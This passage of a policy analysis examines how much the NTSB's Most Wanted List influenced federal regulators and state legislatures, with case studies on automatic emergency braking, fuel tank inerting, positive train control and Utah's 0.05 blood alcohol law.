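FMCSA told the NTSB that it lacked the research and crash data to go further, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as unacceptable. The case therefore counts as a failure in NTSB records, although interstate truck and bus drivers now face fines for using a hand-held phone. The NTSB deserves some credit for the rule, because FMCSA cited the Alexandria bus crash and the recommendation that followed it. But FMCSA also drew on its own research and on a 2009 distracted-driving summit organized by LaHood's department, and it had proposed the rule a year before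 the NTSB called for a nationwide ban.

### Automatic emergency braking

Headlines about Gray Summit focused on phones, but the NTSB also found that the lack of forward collision warning systems on the two school buses had made the accident more severe. These systems use radar or cameras to detect a vehicle ahead and alert the driver. Automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes if the driver does not.

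The NTSB had been recommending collision warnings since the mid-1990s, according to the ABA Journal. In 2001 it asked the Transportation Department to set performance standards for these systems on new cars and commercial vehicles, and then to require them on all new commercial vehicles. In 2008 it asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal standards for new vehicles, to find out whether warnings combined with automatic braking would reduce commercial vehicle accidents and, if so, to require them. By December 2011 the NTSB had rated the response to all four of these recommendations unacceptable. Collision avoidance on the roads was an issue area on the Most Wanted List in 2013 and again from 2016 until the list ended. In 2015 the NTSB also asked manufacturers to make collision warnings standard.

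In 2016, before NHTSA required automatic braking, 20 carmakers promised to put it on at least 95 percent of their new cars, SUVs, pickups and vans. NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that auto insurers fund, brokered the deal. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that all 20 met the target several years ago for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds. In the United States, only five sell heavier vehicles covered by the promise, and Stellantis was the last of them to meet the target, in the production year that ended in August 2026.

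The promise was easier to keep than it sounds because it did not require the systems to perform very well. The federal rule NHTSA issued in 2024 requires much more.

| | 2016 voluntary commitment | 2024 federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | At least 95 percent of each carmaker's new vehicles up to 10,000 pounds | New vehicles up to 10,000 pounds |
| Braking | Slow by 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid hitting another vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph |
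| Pedestrians | No requirement | Detect them in daylight and in the dark |
| Deadline | 2023 for vehicles up to 8,500 pounds, 2026 for the rest | September 2029 for major carmakers, which NHTSA proposes to move to September 2031 |

It is hard to say how much the NTSB's publicity contributed to the 2016 commitment. The timing is consistent with some influence, since the agency had listed the issue and written to the manufacturers shortly before. But IIHS influenced the companies more directly, because it tests new cars and publishes ratings that let buyers compare models' automatic braking. The minimum braking performance in the commitment came from one of its tests. IIHS introduced a pedestrian test in 2019 and a harder vehicle test in 2024, and it says that carmakers improved their systems in response.

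Automatic braking was also far better suited to voluntary action than a phone ban. Twenty companies could agree among themselves to adopt technology that was already on sale, and their customers did not have to give up anything or remember to use it.

Congress required the federal rule. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) traces the requirement from a 2020 bill, through another in 2021, to the infrastructure law Congress passed later that year. The group, an alliance of insurers and consumer, medical and safety organizations, itself campaigns for such laws. The final rule for passenger cars came 23 years after the NTSB's 2001 recommendation and is still not in force.

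On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to delay the automatic emergency braking mandate by two years. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency issues a final decision, and the public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, although the headline of NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* makes the delay sound final. The agency argues that the technology has improved more slowly than it expected. In preliminary tests, systems on 2025 models could not consistently avoid a collision at high speed or in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on systems that brake when they should not.

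Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary and points out that 90 percent of new cars already have some form of automatic braking. But a car can satisfy the 2016 commitment by slowing from 25 mph to 15 and still fall far short of the federal standard, so that figure does not show that carmakers could meet the 2029 deadline. It may still be evidence that they have had plenty of time to improve on the commitment's weak requirement.

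Three of the four recommendations the NTSB repeated after Gray Summit were about commercial vehicles. Neither the carmakers' commitment nor the 2024 rule applies to vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so neither would put automatic braking on full-size school buses like the two in that crash.

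## Pressure on federal regulators, directly and through Congress

The NTSB can press a federal regulator directly, through letters and public criticism, or try to persuade Congress to decide for the regulator. NHTSA wrote its automatic braking rule because Congress ordered it to, two decades after the NTSB first asked.

### Letters, verdicts and hearings

The NTSB presses regulators directly mostly through correspondence. The FAA receives the most, and by June 2007 it had received 3,700 of the NTSB's 12,600 recommendations. The FAA keeps a public database of these recommendations and its replies going back to 1963. If the NTSB rates a reply "unacceptable", the exchange can go on for a decade or more. The rating carries no penalty, so it matters only if other people notice it.

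From 2003, the law also required the Secretary of Transportation to report to Congress every February 1 on the "regulatory status" of each listed recommendation to the department (U.S. Code, 2019). The department seems to have interpreted this requirement loosely. Its page *DOT Response to the Most Wanted List* describes the January 2022 report as "highlighting recent DOT actions" that pertained to the list. The department could also leave out fishing and passenger vessels, as it did in its 2016 report, because the Coast Guard, which regulates them, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. Congress repealed the requirement in May 2024, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 49*, five months after the list ended.

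A hearing puts more pressure on an agency than a written report does, because agency officials have to answer questions in public. Reports that the FAA was slow to act on the list led a House subcommittee to hold a hearing in June 2007 (AIN, 2007). *Board's Chairman Chides FAA for No Action on Recommendations* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2007) reported that the NTSB had coded five of the six aviation issues red. NTSB chairman Mark Rosenker and Margaret Gilligan, a senior FAA safety official, both testified, and the subcommittee questioned them together.

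A congressional hearing can get a regulator to commit to a public deadline, but it can't ensure that the regulator meets it. At the hearing transcribed in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *The National Transportation Safety Board's Most Wanted Aviation Safety Improvements* (2007), the chairman, Jerry Costello, asked when the FAA would finish its rule on fuel tank explosions, and Gilligan committed the agency to the end of the year. The FAA published the rule the following July, more than six months late.

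Rosenker told the members that publicity from the list put the FAA in "a little more energetic mode". But he also called the FAA a partner and gave it a B for adopting 82 percent of the NTSB's recommendations. Representative Peter DeFazio asked whether Congress should use a pending FAA bill to require more meaningful responses, such as interim progress reports. Rosenker did not endorse the idea and asked only for faster action. The NTSB has some reason to be polite because it needs the FAA's cooperation on every airline accident, but Rosenker would probably have lost little by agreeing.

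### What officials may say to Congress

The Anti-Lobbying Act of 1919, now section 1913 of Title 18, bars federal agencies from spending appropriated money to influence legislation unless Congress has expressly authorized it. Officials may still answer requests from members of Congress and ask Congress, through official channels, for laws they think they need to do their work. In 2002 Congress extended the ban to lobbying of state and local governments and replaced its criminal penalties with civil ones.

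The Justice Department reads the act narrowly. It concluded in 1989 that the act mainly prohibits large "grass roots" campaigns, in which an agency spends more than about $50,000 urging the public to contact legislators. Officials can still meet members of Congress, give speeches and write articles in support of a bill.

Congress's annual spending laws also restrict publicity designed to support or defeat a pending bill. GAO decides whether agencies have complied, and it looks for a clear appeal to the public to contact Congress. In 2015 it found the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the restriction by linking from a blog post to advocacy groups' pages that made such an appeal.

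An NTSB chair can testify that Congress should require a safety device, advise committee staff on the wording, and repeat the argument to reporters, but the NTSB is not allowed to pay for a mailing that asks people to call their representatives and demand a vote for the bill. A private safety group can send that mailing and quote the NTSB in it, so it matters that the list is useful to such groups.

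The NTSB has more freedom than most agencies in what it tells Congress. GAO notes that the 1974 act that made it independent gave it the job of advocating safety improvements as well as proposing them. Under section 1113 of Title 49, no other part of the government may require the NTSB to submit its testimony or legislative proposals for review before they go to Congress. FAA officials normally have to clear theirs with the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). NHTSA also may not spend money urging state legislators to support or oppose a specific pending bill, although its officials may testify if invited.

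### Cost, feasibility and politics

Regulators must also weigh costs, a constraint the NTSB does not share. *Barriers*, a chapter of a 1998 National Academies report on aircraft safety, explains that the FAA must compare the cost of a new rule with the value of its benefits. At the time, the Transportation Department valued each life saved at $2.7 million. The Secretary's office or OMB checked the analysis of major rules, and the FAA rarely adopted a recommendation unless it could show that the benefits exceeded the costs. If it refused a recommendation, it could face harsh public criticism that seldom mentioned this requirement.

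Even a rule that passes the test can take years to issue. The National Academies found that the FAA often took five to ten years to write or change a rule, and that more than 300 rules and proposals were awaiting action at the agency in January 1998. Some airlines put off improvements because they feared the eventual rule would make them redo the work.

Gilligan (2007) gave the FAA's view in *The Most Wanted List of the National Transportation Safety Board*, her written statement for the House hearing. The NTSB's recommendations "represent the ideal", she wrote, while the FAA must by law take account of "certain realities". She also doubted the value of some requests. The NTSB wanted better flight recorders, but she argued that recorders do not in themselves prevent accidents and that investigators had found a probable cause for every major accident with the equipment they had. This is a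 fair point about priorities, although a better recorder can help prevent future accidents by letting investigators explain a crash faster or more fully.

Sometimes an agency did a good deal of useful work but still received a red code because it and the NTSB disagreed about the form of a remedy. The FAA had issued dozens of orders on flying in icing conditions, each for particular aircraft models. The NTSB rated this response unacceptable because it wanted general standards for existing and future aircraft. Tom Haueter, the NTSB's aviation safety director, told the House Subcommittee on Aviation that the FAA was dealing with the problem one airplane at a time, as accidents and incidents revealed it.

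Eight of the ten recipients that GAO interviewed said the recommendations behind the list could limit its usefulness, and recipients complained that the NTSB did not consider cost, technical feasibility or political sensitivities. The truck regulator FMCSA, which had declined to ban hands-free phones, said the NTSB often worded its recommendations so prescriptively that only a new rule would satisfy them, and that writing rules is politically sensitive.

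The clearest example on cost is the Federal Railroad Administration's (FRA) decision not to pursue a rule requiring breathalyzers for operators on all trains, which the NTSB had recommended. The FRA estimated that the devices would cost about $80 million to install and $20 million a year to maintain. That comes to $280 million over ten years, before discounting. By 2020 the Transportation Department valued a life at roughly $10 million, so to break even the devices would have had to prevent about 28 deaths over the ten years, or an equivalent mix of deaths, injuries and damage.

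The NTSB replied that it asks whether an action could stop an accident from recurring, not whether it would be easy. Officials told GAO that technology and politics change. They said that when the NTSB first recommended positive train control in 1970, the technology was not available, but the agency knew it could be developed. The NTSB still left recipients to estimate the cost of its recommendations.

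The reply is persuasive on feasibility. If the NTSB had asked only for equipment already on sale, manufacturers and regulators would have had less reason to develop anything better. The reply is weaker on cost, because a technology that becomes available may still not be worth its cost.

### The dates of four campaigns

Four campaigns give an idea of how much the list added to the other pressures on a regulator.

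| Issue | NTSB request | On the list | Major accident | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel tank explosions | December 1996 | May 1997 to October 2008 | TWA 800, July 1996 | None requiring the rule | FAA rule, July 2008 |
| Aircraft seats for children under two | Late 1970s; again in May 1990 | May 1999 to November 2006 | United 232, July 1989 | None | FAA refusal, August 2005 |
| Positive train control | 1970 | September 1990 to October 2008; several editions from 2013 | Chatsworth, September 2008 | October 2008 | Railroads finished in December 2020 |
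| Safety management systems for charter operators | 2016 | 2019 to 2023 | Akron, November 2015 | December 2020, for manufacturers only | FAA rule, April 2024 |

### Fuel tank explosions

TWA Flight 800 exploded because fuel vapor ignited in its nearly empty center wing tank, which had been warmed by air conditioning equipment beneath it. Airliner designers had tried to keep sparks and other ignition sources out of fuel tanks, but accepted that the vapor inside would sometimes be explosive.

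In its *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter sent five months after the crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to end that practice. It suggested inerting, or replacing oxygen in the tank with a gas such as nitrogen so that nothing can burn. Military aircraft had used nitrogen for more than 25 years, but the NTSB conceded that the equipment would be expensive and perhaps impractical on some airliners. In an urgent companion recommendation, it asked for interim changes in operating procedures, such as loading cooler fuel into the center tank before takeoff.

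The Board put the issue on the list in May 1997, according to the NTSB's record of changes. (*NTSB Chairman Commends FAA on Major Advancement In Aviation Safety*, a press release on AviationPros, incorrectly gives 2002.) The FAA first replied that explosion-proof tanks would need "a major change in design concept", FlightGlobal reported. The FAA published the recommendations for comment in the Federal Register in April 1997 and later asked a committee of industry and government experts to study the options.

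In 2001 a second group of experts estimated that inerting would cost about $20 billion and concluded that this far exceeded the benefits. A Thai Airways 737 had exploded on the ground in Bangkok that March, killing a flight attendant. Carol Carmody, the NTSB's acting chairman, cited that accident when she told Flight International that the cost-benefit analysis disappointed her.

But the group also recommended more research, and FAA engineers kept working on the problem. In May 2002 they unveiled a prototype that was lighter and simpler than the military systems. Meanwhile, the FAA was learning how hard it was to eliminate every ignition source. Design reviews under a 2001 regulation found more than 200 that nobody had known about, according to Gilligan, and the agency concluded from that number that it had to deal with the vapor too.

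The FAA announced a proposed fuel tank rule in early 2004 but had not published it by July 2005, when the NTSB complained publicly around the ninth anniversary of the TWA Flight 800 crash. The NTSB's Mark Rosenker said tanks were "as flammable today as they were in 1996", Claims Journal reported. The FAA published the proposal that November. Four months is too short to draft such a rule, but the complaint may have hurried its release.

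Airlines and manufacturers objected to the cost. The airlines' trade association and Airbus asked the FAA to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the work on ignition sources would prevent up to 90 percent of future explosions. The FAA's final rule, *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008), assumed that this work would prevent 50 percent. It estimated that the new requirements would prevent one or two accidents in 35 years and that the loss of a full large airliner would cost society at least $1.2 billion. The rule affected about 2,700 airplanes already in service and 2,300 not yet delivered.

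The FAA's model gave only a 23 percent probability that the quantified benefits would exceed the costs, according to GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Aviation Administration* (2008). Recommendations with figures like that rarely became rules. The FAA justified this rule partly by arguing that the public might mistake another explosion for terrorism, which could disrupt flights across the country. It also said it should address catastrophic threats whenever it had a practical solution. A decade of public pressure may have made officials more willing to accept those arguments, but the memory of 230 deaths and the FAA's pride in its own invention could have had the same effect.

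The urgent recommendation went on the list in the same year as the main request, but it is a better test of the list because it required no new technology. One way to keep tanks cooler was to ventilate parked airplanes with cool air from the terminal instead of running their own air conditioning. The FAA encouraged this, but after the recommendation had spent ten years on the list, the agency still had not required it. When FAA staff surveyed airlines in 2004, 94 percent of daily flights did not rely exclusively on ground air. In 2007 the FAA was still promoting the practice as voluntary, and the final rule only gave airlines an extra year to modify their fleets if they adopted it.

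### Children under two

The campaign to require infant seats on aircraft failed, although the remedy was simple and the seats were already on sale. On July 19, 1989, United Flight 232 crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa. Four small children were aboard without seats of their own, and one of them died. In May 1990 the NTSB asked the FAA to require a restraint for every infant and small child.

The FAA's main objection was that the rule could cause more child deaths than it prevented. Parents who had to buy another ticket might drive instead, and driving is far more dangerous per mile than flying. This argument appeared in a 1995 report to Congress. Even so, the FAA asked for comments on a requirement in 1998, and in December 1999 its administrator, Jane Garvey, said that the agency would introduce one. The Board had added child occupant protection to the list seven months earlier. Garvey's announcement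 is the best evidence that listing helped, but the FAA had started work before the listing and never issued the rule. In August 2005 it formally refused, citing the risk on the roads.

The case against requiring child restraints depended on how many families would drive instead of fly. In 2003 the pediatrician Thomas Newman and two colleagues estimated that mandatory restraints would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in U.S. air crashes. They calculated that extra road deaths would cancel out that benefit if somewhere between 5 and 10 percent of the affected families switched to driving. NTSB staff disputed the FAA's premise in a 2004 analysis, which found no clear relationship between past shifts away from flying and road deaths.

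That was the right kind of reply because it addressed the FAA's reasoning with evidence. It did not settle how parents would react to paying for an infant's seat, which would depend on the fare. If airlines sold infant seats cheaply, fewer families would drive and the case for a requirement would be much stronger. The NTSB could not set fares, and publicity about the danger of holding a baby on one's lap did not address the FAA's point about families driving instead.

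The Board dropped infant restraints from the list in November 2006. Seven months later, Rosenker told the House Subcommittee on Aviation that the NTSB occasionally removed an item because an agency had said it would not act. Counting every removal as a success therefore overstates what the list achieved. The NTSB renewed its request for infant restraints in 2010, but the exemption remains.

### Positive train control

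On its archive page, the NTSB credits the list with regulations requiring positive train control, a system that brakes trains automatically. There is some reason to doubt this, because the NTSB first recommended the technology in 1970 and listed it in September 1990, but railroads still had no general duty to install it 18 years after the listing.

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train whose engineer had been texting ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. On October 16 the president signed a law requiring positive train control on major freight lines that carried certain hazardous materials and on lines with regular passenger service. The NTSB took positive train control off the Most Wanted List the same month.

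The crash helps explain the timing, but earlier crashes had not led Congress to act. In 1996, while positive train control was on the list, a collision at Silver Spring, Maryland, killed 11 people, and Congress did not order railroads to install the system. By September 2008, however, both chambers had passed a rail safety bill. The House had passed one that required positive train control in October 2007, and the Senate had passed its own version in August 2008. After Chatsworth, members only had to agree on a text and a deadline.

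The NTSB deserves some credit for that preparation. It had investigated the earlier collisions and kept recommending the same remedy. Rosenker said at the 2007 hearing that the agency was "pounding hard" on the issue. The list was part of this effort, but the NTSB could have made the same case to Congress without it.

The law mattered more than the list because it left the FRA no choice. The FRA estimated in 2010 that the requirement would cost about 20 times its safety benefits, so the agency would have struggled to justify such a broad rule without the law. Railroads were slow even with the law, and Congress extended the deadline from the end of 2015 to 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions. The NTSB put the issue back on the list in 2013 and kept pressing for completion, which the FRA announced in December 2020. By then the railroads faced a legal deadline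 and possible fines, so the list served at most as a reminder.

### Safety management systems for charter operators

A safety management system is a company's formal process for looking for hazards, deciding what to do about them, and checking whether its measures work. Supporters had promoted the idea long before the NTSB's campaign on charter flights. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF President Promotes Safety Management Systems Before Congress* (2007) records that the foundation's president, William Voss, argued for it at the same House hearing on the list. The Board made safety management systems an issue area in 2011, and the FAA required them of scheduled airlines in 2015.

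Charter operators remained exempt from the requirement to have safety management systems. In November 2015 a chartered jet crashed into an apartment building in Akron, Ohio, killing all nine people on board. The NTSB found serious failings at the company that operated the jet, and in 2016 it asked the FAA to require safety management systems at all charter operators. The NTSB included charter safety in general on its 2019 list. On the 2021 list, it made the request for safety management systems a heading and extended it to all flights that carry paying passengers.

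The FAA preferred a voluntary program. *FAA Responds to NTSB's "Most Wanted" Safety Recommendations*, an article by Pimentel in Flying, summarized a fact sheet in which the agency said it was reviewing whether a requirement would be feasible. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, Congress passed a law in December 2020 ordering the agency to require safety management systems at aircraft manufacturers. The law did not mention charter operators, but the FAA included them, along with air tour companies, in the rule it proposed in January 2023. It issued the final rule in April 2024 and gave charter operators until May 2027 to comply.

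This is probably the strongest of the four cases for the NTSB's influence. The FAA cited the NTSB's recommendations when it included charter operators in its rule, which Congress had not told it to do. But the 737 MAX law had already required the FAA to write a rule on the subject, and adding another group of companies to a rule is easier than starting a new one.

The 2021 list also called for crash-resistant recorders on more aircraft, but Pimentel reported that the FAA was not considering a requirement for certain turbine-powered ones. Both requests were on the list, but only the one for safety management systems had a related law that already required the FAA to write a rule. The comparison is rough, since recorders must also be bought and installed, and cost may explain part of the difference.

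## Working with state legislatures

States write most laws on drivers and boaters, whereas the FAA can change the rules for every airline in the country at once. State legislatures decide who must wear a seat belt, how much a person may drink before driving, and what training a boater needs. When the NTSB wants such a law changed, it often sends the same recommendation to all 50 states and the District of Columbia. GAO counted 11 such recommendations on the 2019–2020 list.

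In its annual statistics, the NTSB counts each new recommendation once but counts closures separately for each recipient. A recommendation to 51 governments can therefore produce dozens of closures and still be open. Even the six to ten years that the NTSB's guidance allows for state legislation may be too short for that many legislatures to act.

The NTSB treats one state's law as a success. That standard is sensible for a two-year list, especially if the first state's experience helps persuade others, but it is a poor measure of a whole campaign because the other 49 states may never act.

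In 2023 the NTSB recorded 28 instances of testimony or legislative support to state legislative committees, and its annual report names 14 states where it did this work. One division tracks state bills and gives officials technical help with drafting. Another briefs legislators on highway safety and prepares testimony for board members and senior staff to give. The report does not record what happened to the bills, so the count measures only the agency's effort.

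Because federal law limits lobbying by agencies, the NTSB needs a legislator to sponsor a bill and private groups to campaign for it. Fourteen of the 20 organizations that GAO interviewed said they could use recommendations on the list as evidence, for instance to support their lobbying. To promote ignition interlocks, which stop a car from starting if the driver has been drinking, one advocacy group showed a state legislature that the devices were on the list.

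### The case for a limit of 0.05

In May 2013 every state had a blood alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per deciliter for most adult drivers. Driving at or above that limit is an offense even without other proof of impairment. In its report *Reaching Zero*, the NTSB asked the states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico to lower the limit to 0.05 or less.

People disagree even about how much alcohol it takes to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.05. The American Beverage Institute, a restaurant group, told the Daily Herald that two beers would put a 150-pound man over 0.05 and that one drink could put a 120-pound woman over it. The sponsor of Utah's bill told a Senate committee that a 160-pound person would need about four and a half cans of the state's weak beer within an hour. The weaker beer probably explains only part of the difference.

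Laboratory studies had found that some driving skills decline at blood alcohol levels as low as 0.01. One crash study that the NTSB cited found that drivers were 1.38 times as likely to crash at 0.05 as when sober, and 2.69 times as likely at 0.08. Another found that drivers between 0.05 and 0.08 had roughly 3 to 17 times a sober driver's risk of a fatal crash, depending on the driver's age and the type of crash.

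These figures show that drivers below the old limit are dangerous, but not that a lower limit would change their behavior. The NTSB therefore looked at places that had already lowered their limits. A study of several European countries found that a change from 0.08 to 0.05 reduced traffic deaths by 8 to 12 percent among people aged 18 to 49. Fatal crashes fell by 18 percent in Queensland and 8 percent in New South Wales after those Australian states made the same change. In the United States, 14 studies of the earlier move from 0.10 to 0.08 found reductions of 5 to 16 percent in alcohol-related crashes, injuries or deaths.

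One objection to a lower limit is that most alcohol-impaired drivers in fatal crashes are well over 0.08 and already breaking the law. The NTSB replied that a lower limit changes behavior at every level of drinking. This is plausible if the law persuades people to arrange a ride home before they start drinking, because they then don't have to judge how drunk they are.

The NTSB's proposal to lower the drunk-driving limit to 0.05 had little support at first. According to ABC7's *Drunken driving*, a news report on the announcement, Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the Auto Club and NHTSA did not endorse it, and states and the restaurant and bar industry were not expected to welcome it. The National Academies recommended the same limit in 2018, which gave the NTSB's case independent scientific support.

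The NTSB included the request among the Focused 46 in 2019 and argued for it in an opinion piece in Fortune (2019), which noted that commercial drivers already had a limit of 0.04. But one advocacy group told GAO that it disagreed with the NTSB's focus on lowering state limits, although it liked other recommendations on impaired driving. GAO did not name the group, but it interviewed both Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the Foundation for Advancing Alcohol Responsibility, so the objection may have come from either side of the usual argument about alcohol.

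### How Utah passed its law

*Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022), a study for NHTSA, traces the law back to October 2013, when experts explained the research behind the NTSB's recommendation to two Utah legislative committees and a state advisory council. No bill followed for more than three years.

In January 2016 Norman Thurston, a Republican state representative from Provo, asked the Utah Highway Patrol about its main safety problems. It named speeding, seat belts and drinking drivers. The local AAA motoring club suggested that he contact the NTSB, and he chose drink-driving after seeing the NTSB's research. He introduced House Bill 155 in January 2017.

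At the first committee hearing, Thurston presented the NTSB's vice chair, Bella Dinh-Zarr, as his opening witness. She told legislators that the purpose was to separate drinking from driving, not to arrest more people. She also said that a 0.05 limit would cut fatal crashes nationwide by 11 percent and save 1,800 lives a year. The 11 percent figure applies to fatal alcohol crashes, as a later NTSB press release stated. Saving 1,800 lives would reduce the roughly 37,000 annual road deaths by about 5 percent.

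Dinh-Zarr also testified in the Senate, but much of the support was local. The Highway Patrol said its officers already arrested people for impairment and would not need to change their methods. The Utah Medical Association liked the simpler message. The director of the state's criminal justice commission said his office did not usually support bills that merely sounded tough on crime, but the evidence had convinced it to support this one. Utah legislators probably gave these witnesses at least as much weight as an official from Washington.

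Utah's criminal defense lawyers warned that under the bill, a person could lose a driver's license for 120 days, and perhaps a job, after one or two drinks. They also feared it would hurt tourism. The Libertas Institute, a Utah policy group, pointed out that arrested drunk drivers had an average blood alcohol level of 0.15, and argued for heavier penalties on those drivers instead. The speaker of the House also opposed the bill.

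Utah's bill to set a 0.05 blood alcohol limit for drivers passed the House by 48 votes to 26 and the Senate by 17 to 12. Three senators changing sides would have defeated it. Governor Gary Herbert signed it on March 23, 2017, but it did not take effect until December 30, 2018, which gave opponents 21 months to stop it. An advocacy group ran advertisements in Idaho and Nevada with the headline "Utah: Come on Vacation, Leave on Probation". At two demonstrations for legislators, volunteers drank until they reached 0.05 and then took roadside sobriety tests. All of them said they would not drive after drinking that much.

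Two bills to delay the law failed in 2018. One would have made Utah wait until three other states had passed the same limit, which could have postponed the law indefinitely.

The NTSB had a real part in this. Thurston was looking for a safety measure to sponsor and might well have chosen speeding or seat belts if the agency had not already done the research. But there is little sign that the Most Wanted List mattered. Impaired driving was on it throughout, yet Thomas and colleagues' timeline includes the NTSB's 2013 report and AAA's suggestion but not the list.

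### What happened to Utah's crashes

Thomas and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Utah's monthly crash records from January 2010 until the law passed in March 2017. They used the model to project the earlier trend and seasonal pattern through 2019, then compared the projection with what happened. They estimated separate effects for the 21 months between the law's passage and its effective date, and for the first 12 months after it took effect.

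| Measure | Change before the law took effect | Change in its first year |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes per mile driven | −11.5% | −9.6% |
| Single-vehicle crashes at night per mile | −12.3% | −7.8% (not significant) |
| Crashes per mile with a driver measured at 0.05 or more | −24.0% | −14.7% (not significant) |
| Share of crash drivers measured at 0.05 or more | −22.7% | −22.5% |
| Share of crash drivers with a positive alcohol test in police reports | −6.8% (not significant) | −14.6% |

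Fatal crashes were too rare for this method, so the researchers compared 2016 with 2019. Over that period, Utah's fatal crashes fell from 259 to 225 and deaths fell from 281 to 248. People also drove more, so the fatal crash rate per mile fell even more, by 19.8 percent, compared with 5.6 percent in the rest of the country. Arizona, Colorado and Nevada did not improve as much as Utah.

The NTSB (2022) announced that the study had "validated" its recommendation. Pew Charitable Trusts (2022) was just as confident in its headline, *Utah's Tougher DUI Law Cut Deaths, Study Finds*. There are several reasons to be more cautious.

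The fall in all crashes is too large for the law to explain. The model estimated the fall at about 26 crashes per 100 million miles in the period after passage, but in 2016 Utah police recorded a positive alcohol test in only about three crashes per 100 million miles. Preventing all of those would account for about a ninth of the fall. Police surely miss some drinking drivers, but they would have to miss most of them for the law to explain the rest. So either something else was making Utah's roads safer, or the model projected too many crashes. The actual crash rate in 2019 was only about 3 percent lower than in 2016.

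The alcohol figures are uncertain too. About 96.5 percent of the crash records had no blood alcohol reading for any driver, so a change in how often police tested drivers or recorded the results could look like a change in drinking. The rate of crashes with a driver measured at 0.05 or more was 1.51 per 100 million miles in 2016, fell to 1.32 in 2018, and rose to 1.47 in the law's first year. The 1.47 rate is still below the projection, but a rise is not what one would expect if the law had become more effective once police could enforce it.

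The improvement began almost two years before the limit changed. The researchers suggest that news coverage had already made drivers more careful. In a state survey in late 2018, 27 percent of people who drank thought the limit was already 0.05. A year later, 22 percent of drinkers said they had changed their behavior because of the law, most often by making sure they had a ride. Those answers support the researchers' explanation, but the improvement could also have been unrelated to the law and happened to start in 2017. The model had no comparison state to help distinguish between these explanations.

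The comparison of deaths depends partly on using 2016, the last full year before the law passed, as the baseline. Utah reported 236 traffic deaths in 2011, fewer than in 2019, although people drove less in 2011. The study also ends after one year under the new limit, because the pandemic made 2020 too unusual to include.

The evaluation is better evidence against the opponents' predictions. Alcohol sales and tourism kept growing. Police made 8,512 arrests for exceeding the adult limit in 2019, fewer than in 2016 but about 6 percent more than in 2018. Arrests of drivers with readings between 0.05 and 0.08 rose from 253 to 409, as expected when that range became illegal.

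Taken with the studies from other countries, the Utah results make it likely that the law prevented some deaths, though probably fewer than the drop of nearly 20 percent suggests. They are weaker evidence of what would happen elsewhere. Only about a third of the people in Utah's survey drank at all, and alcohol-related deaths there are below the national average, according to the Utah Department of Public Safety's *Report on Utah's 0.05 BAC Law* (2024).

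### Why 0.08 spread and 0.05 did not

In 2018, the NTSB held a webinar on the lessons of Utah's "legislative journey". Tom Chapman, a Board member, said in 2022 that he hoped other states would see the results of Utah's law and follow. But Automotive Fleet's *NTSB Report* (2022) found that Utah was still the only state with a 0.05 blood alcohol limit that July, and no other state appears to have adopted one by late 2026.

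Legislators in Delaware, New York, Oregon, Hawaii and Washington had proposed the limit by early 2022, but none of the five states had passed it. In 2023 the NTSB supported testimony or other legislative work in all of these states except Delaware, although its annual report does not specify the bills.

The 0.08 limit also began in Utah, in 1983. Congress offered grants for such laws in the late 1990s, and by 2000, 19 states had the limit. That year Congress decided that any state without it by 2004 would begin to lose federal highway construction money, and the other 31 states all complied in time. The rate of adoption rose from about one state a year before the threat to nearly eight a year after it.

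The 0.08 blood alcohol limit was never a heading on the Most Wanted List. The only 1990s heading on drunk driving by adults in the NTSB's archive was administrative license revocation, which lets authorities suspend a driver's license before a conviction.

| State law | Years under a relevant list heading | Federal money | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 limit | None before 2003 | Grants in the late 1990s, then a threat to highway funds | 19 states in 2000, all 50 by 2004 |
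| Administrative license revocation | 1990 to 1997 | Grants in the early 1980s | Most states by 2013 |
| Interlocks for all convicted drunk drivers | 2013 to 2023 | Grants under a 2012 law | 17 states in 2012, probably 14 more by July 2022 |
| 0.05 limit | 2013 to 2023 | Apparently none | Utah only |

The NTSB promoted interlocks alongside the 0.05 limit and under the same list headings, which makes the two useful to compare. In December 2012 it asked the 33 states that did not yet require interlocks for all offenders to do so. Automotive Fleet reported that 14 states and the District of Columbia had acted by July 2022. This must count only new laws, since 17 states already had them when the NTSB asked. Federal grants may explain why interlocks did better than the 0.05 limit. Another possible reason is that interlocks restrict only convicted offenders, while a lower alcohol limit, like the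 phone ban, restricts ordinary voters.

That difference does not explain why the 0.08 limit succeeded, since it also applied to ordinary drivers. Federal money best explains how quickly the last 31 states adopted it, and the threat of losing funds evidently worked much faster than grants had. Campaign groups also matter, partly because they press Congress to attach such conditions to federal funds.

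The NTSB also credits the list with laws on booster seats, drunk boating, life jackets and boater education. Almost every state now requires booster seats for young children. Child safety was on every list from 1999 to 2010, but Congress also offered states grants for booster seat laws in 2005, so the list's effect is hard to separate from that of the grants. Boating stayed on the list for 20 editions, from 1990 to 2009. The NTSB may have helped the boating laws pass, but 20 years is slow for a list of urgent improvements.

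States that act early still matter, because Congress is unlikely to impose a blood alcohol limit on the whole country when only one state has tried it. Congress waited until 19 states had adopted the 0.08 limit before imposing it nationally. Besides trying to persuade states to adopt 0.05, the NTSB asked NHTSA in 2013 to seek authority from Congress to pay incentive grants to states that lowered their limits. Congress does not appear to have created the grants.

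## What the adoption figures show

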